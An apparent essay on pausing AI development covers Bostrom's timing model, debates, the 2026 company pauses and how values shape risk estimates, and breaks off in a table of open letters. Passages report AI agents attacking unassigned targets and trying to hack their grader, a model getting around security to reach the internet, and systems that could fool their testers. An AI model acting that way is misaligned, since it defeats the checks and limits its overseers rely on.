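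A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the leading developer's AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's would carry 30%. A pause would halve the leader's risk to 5%, but the rival might get there first. If the chance of being overtaken is *q*, the total risk with a pause is

**(1 − q) × 5% + q × 30%**

which is below 10% as long as *q* is under 20%. So a leader with a comfortable margin should pause, and one with a rival close behind should not, although both face the same danger.

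In the debate, Gerald Monroe argued that countries wouldn't give up a technology as powerful as AI, since many had built nuclear weapons. Manheim replied that arms treaties had limited how many did, and that countries had also succeeded in banning human cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals. He thought most treaties did some good even when they fell short. By the end he accepted that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had claimed. The ozone case is encouraging, but there is no substitute for more capable AI like the ones chemical companies could sell.

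In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) expected a pause to send alignment research into another "winter", in which plausible but false speculation would become entrenched because nobody could test it. Belrose thought that researchers who worked before modern language models existed had spread misleading ideas about AI. Daniel Filan objected that some of that early work had been right and had anticipated the direction of current research.

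Her argument is strongest against a pause that comes before the models are worth studying, or one that puts safety research under government control, which she also feared. It is weaker against a ban on training larger models in 2026, because researchers would still have the existing ones, which Amodei says already give them plenty to learn from.

**A pause might never end.** Barnett pointed out that governments had never lifted some supposedly temporary bans, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. He thought an indefinite pause would either collapse, with a dangerous jump in capability, or need increasingly harsh international enforcement. Some temporary bans do end. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Manheim doubted that a policy would survive once everyone agreed it was pointless, though Barnett persuaded him that restrictions could delay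 advanced AI by a decade.

The blogger put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he thought that if the world never got AI, there was a greater than 50% chance that people would be dead or their societies in steep decline within a century. He thought engineered diseases were the most likely cause. He could still support short, well-planned pauses, because they might make AI much safer while adding little to the other dangers. Most participants in the debate thought any pause would have to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers.

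### A short pause at the last moment

If safety research goes faster with better models, the best time to stop may be just before the dangerous system goes into use. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models this in two phases. In the first, nobody can build the dangerous system yet, so researchers work on weaker ones. The second begins when a developer has the system but hasn't released it. Researchers can then examine it, run it under restrictions and use it in their own work. Safety research speeds up at once, then slows as they run out of easy problems.

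Bostrom describes the stages, and the last column adds invented numbers for a worked example.

| Stage | Length | Safety progress | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | Varies | Moderate | 10% a year |
| Just after it exists | Weeks to months | Very fast | Half in six months |
| Next | About a year | Fast | 30% in a year |
| Later | Several years | Moderate again | 10% a year |
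| After that | No limit | Very slow | 1% a year |

Suppose the risk would be 40% if the developer released the system as soon as it worked. An 18-month pause between that point and release would lower the risk to 20% after six months and 14% by the end. An 18-month pause before the system exists would lower it only to about 34%. Both pauses delay the benefits equally, so the later one is better.

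The pause should also be short, at least for a planner who counts only people now alive. When the risk is 14%, waiting another year would raise the chance of a successful launch by about 1.6%, but about 2.5% of the people she counts would die during that year. In most of Bostrom's own cases with a burst of safety progress, the best pause likewise lasts months or a few years.

When Bostrom also lets the planner choose the speed of the first phase, hurrying through that phase is often best. In one case, the system would normally be five years away, but the best plan is to launch it in 1.3 years. So a person who accepts the model might oppose any slowdown today and demand one later.

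Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk might be anything from 1% to 99%, and the planner tests it each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth. A system with an 80% risk fails a test 80% of the time. The planner releases a system that keeps passing and holds back one that keeps failing. This is close to the conditional pause from the 2023 debate. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. The scheme would also fail if the system could fool its testers, as the case for a complete stop supposes.

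The advantage of a late pause depends on the burst of progress. If having the finished system made no difference, and research kept lowering the risk by 10% a year, a late pause would do no better than an early one of the same length. The planner would also wait about seven years instead of 18 months. Amodei's comparison of 2023 and 2026 models is some evidence that better systems make for better research, but it doesn't show that the gains come within months or are as large as the example assumes.

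The model also assumes that the system can't cause a catastrophe before its release. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Amodei, they went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He thinks a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could have done catastrophic damage. In the worked example, the late pause is better than the early one unless holding the system unreleased for 18 months carries a risk of catastrophe above 23%. That is a large margin, but someone who expects the system to escape or deceive the people in charge of it might put the risk even higher.

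Finally, a developer has to be able to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. *Pause For Thought* calls a late pause "surgical". In its example, if the West is close to dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should pause for slightly less than two years. But the West might not know how close it is or how far ahead.

### An estimate of what two years would do

In an online discussion after the debate, one person put the chance that AI would directly cause human extinction within 30 years at 4% and doubted that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. Another put that chance at about 6% but thought a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a third to a half.

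The second person argued that AI might go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year. Humans would then have perhaps a few months to make the systems safe before they had to rely on them, and developers might be putting only about 7% of their effort into safety. A two-year slowdown at that point, with 70% of the effort on safety, would give them roughly ten times as long. The first person objected that safety research needs feedback from real use, which a pause would interrupt. The second replied that such fast progress would interrupt the feedback anyway, and that ordinary uses of AI could continue during the slowdown.

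The supporter of the pause also gave enough numbers for a substitution test. They put the chance of a takeover at 30% and judged that, for people now alive, it would be about as bad as three-fifths of them dying, which makes the expected loss 18% of humanity. They considered each year of delay as bad as losing 0.5% of humanity, or 1% over two years. The sceptic gave no figure for the pause's effect, so the table uses 2% as a stand-in and treats the 4% chance of extinction as the whole loss.

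| Estimates | Expected loss | Share removed | Loss prevented | Loss from delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter's own | 18% | One-third | 6% | 1% | Pause |
| Supporter with the sceptic's risk | 4% | One-third | 1.3% | 1% | Pause |
| Supporter with the sceptic's effectiveness | 18% | 2% | 0.4% | 1% | Go ahead |
| Sceptic's own | 4% | 2% | 0.1% | 1% | Go ahead |

With these numbers, swapping the risk estimates changes neither verdict, while swapping the estimates of the pause's effectiveness changes both. But this result depends on how much benefit someone expects from AI. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who expects AI to prevent nearly all of those deaths might put the loss from a two-year delay at 1.6%. The second row then changes to "go ahead", and the size of the risk matters again.

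The supporter's "third to a half" is also a guess, because nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety work removes. But some of this dispute could resolve itself. The supporter wanted a slowdown only if the step from human-level to vastly superhuman AI would otherwise take less than about two and a half years. Someone who expects slower progress could accept that condition and predict that it will never be met.

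### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The change made the race argument part of company policy. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer stop if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

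By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had each halted or postponed some model training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

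Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei said the company would extend the six-week delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. But smaller-scale research continued, and he expected it to make up for part of the lost time. The delay was also much shorter than the year or two that he had said would greatly reduce the risk.

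These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without a treaty or a law. They don't yet show that stopping makes AI safer, or that a company could afford to stop for much longer. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI described its pause as coming "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day the company announced its delay. Investors may not have minded the short delay, but a broker had also begun recommending the shares that day.

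Stopping together is harder than stopping alone. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the idea but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model.

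A joint slowdown by AI companies may also break competition law. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether one would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same news report. Companies would also need a common measure of capability. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass humans. A developer could pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI prefers to measure capability by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this differently.

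Other people don't want the companies to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing it. The leading company has an obvious interest in rules that keep every company in its current place. That is a reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down would fail.

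Amodei has since asked Congress for a law that would include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own. The aim is to keep humans involved as AI takes over more of AI research. Safety work would be exempt.

Governments have done less. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called it a "Cold War playbook". Alberto concluded that the slowdown wasn't going to happen. Later that month, the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed both in *We Must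 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but neither limits how fast anyone develops AI. In November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite the calls to slow down.

A slowdown is easier to arrange than a long moratorium. *Deconfusing pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments can slow AI through ordinary regulation and economic measures without every country's consent, while a moratorium would need unprecedented international cooperation. Events in 2026 have so far fit that description. They may reasonably discourage someone who thinks only a global halt would help, but they give more reason for optimism to someone who hopes for a well-timed delay of a few months.

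### Is doubt about a pause a separate belief?

People who say that a pause wouldn't work may mean that it would remove only a small share of the risk, or that there is hardly any risk to remove. The adversarial collaboration asked about a six-month international halt. If we again assume that the halt causes the whole change in risk, it would remove about 59% of the risk on the concerned group's figures and 10% on the sceptics'. The groups therefore differ by a factor of six on the share of the risk that a halt would remove, but by a factor of more than 200 on the original risk. If a sceptic says the halt would achieve almost nothing, it is mostly because she thinks the original risk is very low.

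A low risk estimate can also be a good reason for a low *e*. If Belrose is right that developers are learning to align AI by working with it, then that work keeps the danger small, and a pause would interrupt it. The race argument also depends on the level of risk. In the earlier example, a pause was worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken was below 20%. Suppose a pessimist puts the leader's risk at 95% and the rival's at 97%, and still thinks a pause would halve the leader's risk. For her, a pause is worthwhile unless the chance of being overtaken is above 96%, because she thinks the rival getting there first would add little risk. She and an optimist could agree on how likely China is to overtake the leader and still disagree about whether that makes a pause dangerous.

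The anonymous researcher wrote that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment wouldn't change his or her opinion of pausing, which depends on whether a pause leads to a better result than carrying on. By this account, the researcher's belief about whether a pause would help is separate from his or her belief about the risk. But the researcher's preferred pause comes with a condition, and someone who was almost sure that AI was safe would presumably see less point in pausing.

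High hopes for AI can have a similar effect. The blog author fears a future without AI because he believes AI would solve problems that people otherwise couldn't, so a long pause looks dangerous to him. Trump's objection is mainly about winning. He could accept that a pause would prevent a catastrophe and still oppose it if it allowed China to catch up.

Asking people whether they would support a pause without the defects they mention can help show why they doubt it. In this hypothetical pause, every leading country joins, inspectors can catch cheats, safety researchers keep access to the best models, and the pause ends after two years unless all the members renew it. Doubters who would support this version were worried about effectiveness, while those who would still oppose it must have another reason, probably a low estimate of the risk or a strong wish for AI's benefits.

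In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But the danger from authoritarian states would be just as real then, and Anthropic's rivals would still be free to continue. So his case against stopping depends on his belief that companies can make AI safe.

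## Do people's values shape the probabilities they report?

A person who badly wants the cures and wealth that AI might bring has a reason to hope that AI is safe, and that hope may lower the probability of disaster she reports. Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI may find it hard to conclude that the danger is small. If values affect forecasts in this way, some disputes that look factual are partly about values, and a substitution test won't reveal it.

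People's values could shape the probabilities they report in four ways. A person's values may determine which outcomes she counts as a catastrophe. They may affect how much evidence she wants before she believes something. Liking or disliking AI may change how dangerous it seems to her. And her job, reputation and friends may make some answers more comfortable to give than others.

### When the definition contains a value

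*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines existential risk to include both extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically destroy intelligent life's potential for "desirable future development". To apply this definition, people have to decide what is desirable. They have to make a similar judgment to apply a common looser definition, which counts anything that loses most of the future's potential value as a catastrophe.

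Suppose Anna and Ben agree on this forecast for the next few centuries:

- 10%: AI kills everyone.
- 30%: People peacefully hand over government, science and business to AI systems. They have fewer and fewer children and eventually die out in comfort, while the AIs carry on.
- 60%: People stay in charge.

Anna thinks a future without people would have lost nearly everything that matters, so her p(doom) is 40%. Ben, like Sutton, regards the AIs as worthy heirs, so his is 10%. They would make the same bets about anything an observer could check, but an interviewer who asked only for p(doom) would record a large disagreement about what will happen.

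Because "most" is a threshold, even a small difference in values can have this effect. Suppose Anna thinks the AI civilisation would be worth 40% as much as a human one, and Ben thinks 60%. Anna still counts the handover as a catastrophe and Ben doesn't, so they still report 40% and 10%. But Anna's expected loss is 28% of the future's value, and Ben's is 22%. The second comparison is more useful for deciding about a pause, and it shows that they hardly disagree.

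Clara thinks AI successors would be worthy heirs only if they were conscious, and she thinks there is a 50% chance they would be. Her p(doom) is 25%. Unlike Anna and Ben, she might change that number if scientists learned more about consciousness.

This probably matters most in interviews and open-ended surveys, where people decide for themselves what "doom" or "severe disempowerment" covers. It can't explain the gap in the adversarial collaboration, where the organisers defined existential catastrophe by population and economic output and the two groups still ended at 0.12% and 20%. But the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the collaboration's definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad.

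### How much evidence is enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't keep ethics out of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of an ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that their bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and how they had chosen that standard.

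Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child has more to lose from a mistake than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. A scientist can't serve both of them by declaring the vaccine safe, but they can both use the same probability. The rule for weighing a pause relies on this division of labour when it keeps *p* separate from the stakes.

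Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports that number. That hypothesis could also be wrong, and the mistake could do harm. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that a person may feel 60% confident that a horse will win without accepting any hypothesis about the number 60.

That seems right about private beliefs, but anyone who publishes a number has to choose a method, stop gathering evidence at some point and round the result. Katie Steele made a related argument in 2012 about scientists who advise governments. They often have to express their beliefs using a term from a fixed scale, such as "likely" or "very likely". If neither term fits exactly, the choice depends on which error would be worse. An AI researcher who thinks the risk is between 5% and 10% faces the same choice when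 a survey requires one number.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe also have to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases they treat as comparable. Suppose a forecaster counts AI as one more major technology, and knows of 100 earlier ones that didn't kill everyone. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, then gives a chance of 1 in 102, or about 1%, that the next one will. If she instead compares AI to the arrival of a more capable species, she might put the risk at 50%. Suppose she combines the two estimates. If she gives the species comparison a weight of 10%, her overall estimate is about 6%, and if she gives it 40%, about 21%. With the starting values in the rule for weighing a pause, the cutoff is 17%, so she would favour a pause at the higher weight but not at the lower one.

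No data determine which weight she should use. She may settle on 40% if she fears missing a real danger, or 10% if she fears a false alarm.

People who argue about the burden of proof are often making the same kind of choice. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wrote that nobody has built an AI more capable than humans and no technology has been able to kill everyone. The reader added that highly deadly technologies haven't been cheap and easy to copy, and that no supply chain has been automated enough to run without people. The reader concluded that the burden of proof is on those who predict a break with this record.

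The record is good evidence for a low starting estimate, or *prior*. But a burden of proof is a rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Courts presume that a defendant is innocent because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one, regardless of how many defendants are guilty. Someone who wants AI companies to prove their products are safe puts the burden on the other side for a similar reason. Both are reasonable rules for deciding what to do, but a forecaster who uses either one to choose a probability is letting her view of which mistake is worse affect her forecast.

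She may then count those costs twice. Suppose she raises her estimate from 6% to 21% because extinction would be so terrible. The rule multiplies that estimate by the loss, so she has in effect treated extinction as three and a half times as bad as she thinks it is. This is a good reason to aim for Jeffrey's separation, even if Rudner was right that nobody can achieve it completely.

There is some experimental evidence that people adjust probabilities like this. In a 2009 study in *Cognition*, Harris, Corner and Hahn gave participants a picture that directly showed the chance of an event. When people could do something about the event, they judged it more likely if its consequences were extremely bad than if they were fairly neutral. The researchers' explanation was that underestimating the chance of a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it.

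Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI catastrophe. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked US voters and AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks separately. Both groups rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, as less likely than the other risks but more harmful. So people don't simply call the worst outcomes the most likely. But the severity of existential risks might still have raised the probabilities they gave.

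### Do people think what they like is safe?

People who think a technology is very useful usually think it is also fairly safe. We might expect the opposite, because dangerous activities that do little good tend to disappear, which would leave the riskier technologies as the more useful ones. In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic found that the link between perceived usefulness and safety depended on how people felt about the technology. People who liked a technology tended to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

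In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it. They expected this to happen more when people have no time to think, so they asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 activities and technologies, and gave about half the students only five seconds per rating. The average correlation between an item's perceived risk and benefit was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and +0.07. A second analysis, which compared each student's answers across the items, found a smaller difference of borderline significance.

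In a second experiment, American students read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After one group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. Their rating of its benefits rose from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text hadn't mentioned any benefits.

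Individual students were less predictable. The texts had their intended effect only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the expected direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. On the same ten-point scale, the rating that the text did not discuss changed as follows:

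| What participants read | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefits rose by 0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risks fell by 0.14 |

The effect replicated, except that reading that a technology had few benefits did not make participants see it as more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues stress that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feelings cause the effect. Perhaps people instead take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

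The closest test for AI is the German survey by Brauner and colleagues (August 2025 version). Among experts, the correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.30, about half as strong as among the public. Experts who had a more favourable view of the AI developments they rated also thought those developments were more likely to happen, with a correlation of 0.39. There was almost no such relationship among the public.

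The experts' answers could reflect wishful thinking, or people who expect AI to achieve a great deal may choose to work on it. An expert may also like the developments because she understands what they could do. Whatever the reason, the correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the experts' expectations.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit is weaker for AI than for some older technologies. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, cites growing evidence that many people consider AI both very beneficial and very risky. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* found that people who saw more risk in medical AI liked it slightly more, contrary to the researchers' prediction, perhaps because they were also thinking about the benefits. Amodei likewise expects enormous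 benefits and takes the danger seriously.

How people feel about a technology affects how risky they say it is, but nobody has shown that it affects the probability they give for human extinction. Rating a risk in five seconds is also very different from spending 80 hours in the adversarial collaboration, as the median sceptic did. If careful thought weakens the effect, as the first experiment suggests, the effect should be smaller among people who have studied the question.

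Even a small effect could matter to someone close to her cutoff. Suppose a supporter of the five-year pause puts the risk at 20% and her cutoff is 17%. She then learns that AI's benefits will be 10% larger than she thought, but nothing new about the danger. Her cutoff rises to about 18.3%, so she still favours the pause. If the good news also makes AI seem safer to her, and her estimate of the risk falls to 18%, she will change her mind.

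### Political and cultural worldviews

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that people perceive a risk when something challenges their idea of how society should work. Dan Kahan and other researchers later turned this into a theory called *cultural cognition*. They place people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. An individualist who dislikes regulation, for example, may be reluctant to believe in a danger that would justify more of it.

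Kahan's group tested the idea in 2009 on nanotechnology, which few Americans knew much about. People who received no information held similar opinions whatever their worldview. Among those who read a balanced account of the risks and benefits, hierarchical individualists became more favourable and egalitarian communitarians became less favourable. In a 2012 study of climate change, the group found the sharpest division among people who knew the most science and were best with numbers. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (2020) applied the theory to attitudes to immigration in Europe, where the usual American political labels fit badly.

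The theory's predictions about AI are less obvious. Individualists would be expected to resist talk of catastrophe because it leads to regulation, and egalitarians to distrust a technology that rich companies control. But some of the loudest warnings come from the heads of those companies. In the September 2026 poll for Politico, voters from the two main parties differed only modestly about the danger, and party leaders may explain that gap better than worldviews do.

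Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based mainly on forecasts and causal models may become conflicts of identity. If that happens, the theory of cultural cognition predicts that the best-informed people will move furthest apart. Pollsters could check this with a yearly survey that measures people's worldviews, their knowledge of AI and their probability estimates.

### Jobs, reputations and friends

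People who work on AI safety are far more worried than other AI researchers. In Field's survey, respondents rated how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

These averages are not strong evidence that jobs shape beliefs. Judging by the decimals, they seem to include only seven safety researchers, and most of the safety researchers in the survey came from one fellowship. The differences between academics and people in industry also don't fit an obvious financial motive. People in industry were slightly less confident than academics that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and they disagreed more strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time.

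Selection alone could produce a large gap between safety researchers and other researchers, without anyone being biased or changing their mind. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 25% or more, and the median was 10%. If everyone in that top quarter moved into safety work and nobody else did, all safety researchers would give at least 25%, while most of the rest would give 10% or less.

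There is good evidence from outside AI that interests can also change forecasts. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave participants the file from a lawsuit and randomly assigned them to play the plaintiff or the defendant. Participants earned a bonus for correctly predicting what a judge would award. Plaintiffs still predicted higher awards than defendants, and the gap was more than twice as large when participants learned their role before reading the file rather than after. Because roles were assigned randomly, selection can't explain the result.

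Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found something similar in *Self-Persuasion*, a study of international debating competitions where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to argue. Neither an hour of debate nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed the effect. People who argue professionally that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, might well persuade themselves in the same way.

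Each side has accused the other of letting values shape the probabilities it reports. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wrote that some AI safety experts are paid to be "doomers". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested motives other than money. The reader argued that safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, and that stories about an apocalypse and salvation have always given people a sense of meaning. Superforecasters, the reader argued, would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%.

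But superforecasters also have reputations to protect. They became known for accuracy on ordinary questions, where expecting little change is often right, and one who predicted the end of the world might look foolish. Andreessen invests in AI companies and their employees own shares in them, so both have a financial reason to think AI is safe. In 2023 LeCun accused the heads of the leading AI laboratories of the opposite bias, saying they spread fear so that governments would pass rules to keep out competitors. A critic can therefore find a financial motive for an executive's estimate whether it is high or low, so such a motive doesn't explain why he chose one over the other.

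Friends and colleagues may influence the probabilities people report as much as money does. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the strongest cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, because someone you trust who has studied a question and changed her view has probably seen something you missed. It may also reflect a wish to agree with the group. The Forecasting Research Institute said the lack of convergence raised the question of how much people's beliefs come from explicit arguments, and how much from worldviews or factors unrelated to evidence, such as motivated reasoning.

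Researchers could test whether people usually favor their own side out of loyalty or because they judge it more reliable. They could show participants a new argument and the track record of the person it persuaded, but hide which side that person was on. If participants then responded equally to people from both sides, loyalty would seem the more likely explanation.

### Which came first?

A link between people's values and their risk estimates could arise in several ways. A woman who badly wants AI's benefits may talk herself into a low estimate of the risk. A student who concludes that AI is dangerous may take a safety job, make friends there and only then begin to care about the distant future. Or something else, such as a taste for abstract arguments, may influence both values and estimates.

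Personality is one possible explanation for the different probabilities people report, but nobody gave the participants in the adversarial collaboration a personality test. The organisers noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, so they may have been more conscientious. Early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience.

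Surveys such as Field's, which question each person only once, can't separate these explanations. Researchers could learn more by tracking people who apply to an AI safety fellowship. Suppose applicants put the risk at 15% on average before they apply. If those who were narrowly accepted say 25% two years later, while those who just missed out still say 15%, the fellowship has probably changed their minds, through its arguments or the people they met there. If both groups still say 15%, the worried people were already worried when they applied.

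To test whether wanting AI's benefits lowers people's estimates of its risk, researchers could give a random half of participants a text about cures that AI might bring, then ask everyone for the probability of a precisely defined catastrophe. The text would have to avoid mentioning safety. The design would match the old nuclear power experiment, except that participants would give a probability instead of a ten-point rating. There doesn't seem to be a published version for AI extinction. The readings that Field gave his participants mostly tested whether warnings about technology are persuasive.

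The 2026 Harvard event is weak evidence that people's estimates can change while their values stay the same. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60% of the attendees who knew little about AI risk raised their estimates after one talk and discussion, and none lowered them. Their values are unlikely to have changed in one evening. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them.

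The newcomers may have learned something, or they may have been swayed by a vivid presentation. The study had no comparison group that attended a different talk. Nate Soares, one of the study's two authors, also co-wrote the book the event was about, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The disagreement is so large that it is hard to explain entirely by values. The concerned group's final estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics', while the experiments on technologies moved ratings by about one point out of ten. The two figures can't be compared directly, and people may be much easier to sway when choosing between 0.1% and 1% than when rating natural gas. But so far no experiment has shown that a preference can multiply a probability by anything like 160.

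### What a motive tells us

Even if we could prove that someone's job had influenced her estimate, the estimate might still be right. A person who sells smoke alarms has a reason to exaggerate the danger of fire, but fire is still dangerous. We have to look at the arguments to find out how dangerous AI is.

A person's motives affect how much we should learn from their opinion if we can't judge the arguments ourselves. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then a safety researcher tells us that it is. If she would say so 90% of the time when the danger was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't, her warning should raise our estimate to 33%. If her job raises that 20% to 60%, our estimate should rise only to 14%. If she would say the same thing whatever the truth was, our estimate should stay at 10%.

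It shouldn't fall below 10% just because she is biased. People who dismiss AI risk because those who warn about it have something to gain often make this mistake, and so do people who conclude that AI must be dangerous because those who call it safe own shares in it.

### Asking better questions

Fixed definitions solve the first problem, but they limit what people can report. If a forecasting question counts only deaths, Anna and Ben will give the same answer, but neither can express a view on the peaceful handover. A better survey would ask for the probability of each outcome and then, in a separate question, how much of the future's value would be lost if it happened. The answers would show that Anna and Ben agree about what is likely to happen but disagree about how bad it would be.

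Asking people separately how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept makes it harder for them to express one answer through the other. A forecaster who can say "5%, and that is far too high" has less reason to report 20% just to be taken seriously. The sceptic in the adversarial collaboration who called even a 1% risk high had, in effect, given both answers.

But asking separate questions won't remove the influence of a general feeling about AI. Participants in experiments by Finucane and colleagues rated risks and benefits on separate scales, and their ratings were still linked. Giving people plenty of time seems to help, as does having them explain their estimate to someone who disagrees.

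Scoring forecasts gives people a reason not to let their feelings or their colleagues sway the probabilities they report. A common method, the Brier score, penalizes a forecast by the square of its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of some accident is 5%. She minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. The expected penalty is 0.0475 if she reports 5% and 0.07 if she reports 20% to be on the safe side.

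The method fails for extinction, because she will be scored only if it doesn't happen, so her best strategy is to report zero, whatever she believes. Researchers therefore have to score forecasts of smaller or earlier events, such as those covered by the adversarial collaboration's questions that close by 2030. The scores should show which group understood the next few years better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should make us trust the same group about 2100.

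## Did the open letters on AI risk divide people over probabilities or values?

An open letter gives people only the choice of signing or not, so it is hard to tell from their choice how large they think a risk is and whether they think it is worth running, which a survey can ask separately. Someone might sign because they expect a catastrophe, have little tolerance for risk, believe in the proposed remedy, or just want the subject in the newspapers, and a refusal is just as hard to interpret.

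Four short texts have shaped most of the argument:

- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- **May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published one sentence that ranked extinction from AI among the world's priorities.
- **October 2025.** The Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met.
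- **July 2026.** More than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down.

None of these texts gives a probability of catastrophe.

| Text | How likely is the danger? | How much risk is acceptable? | Would slowing down help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | AI "can pose profound risks" | Systems must be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Assumes that six months would be useful |
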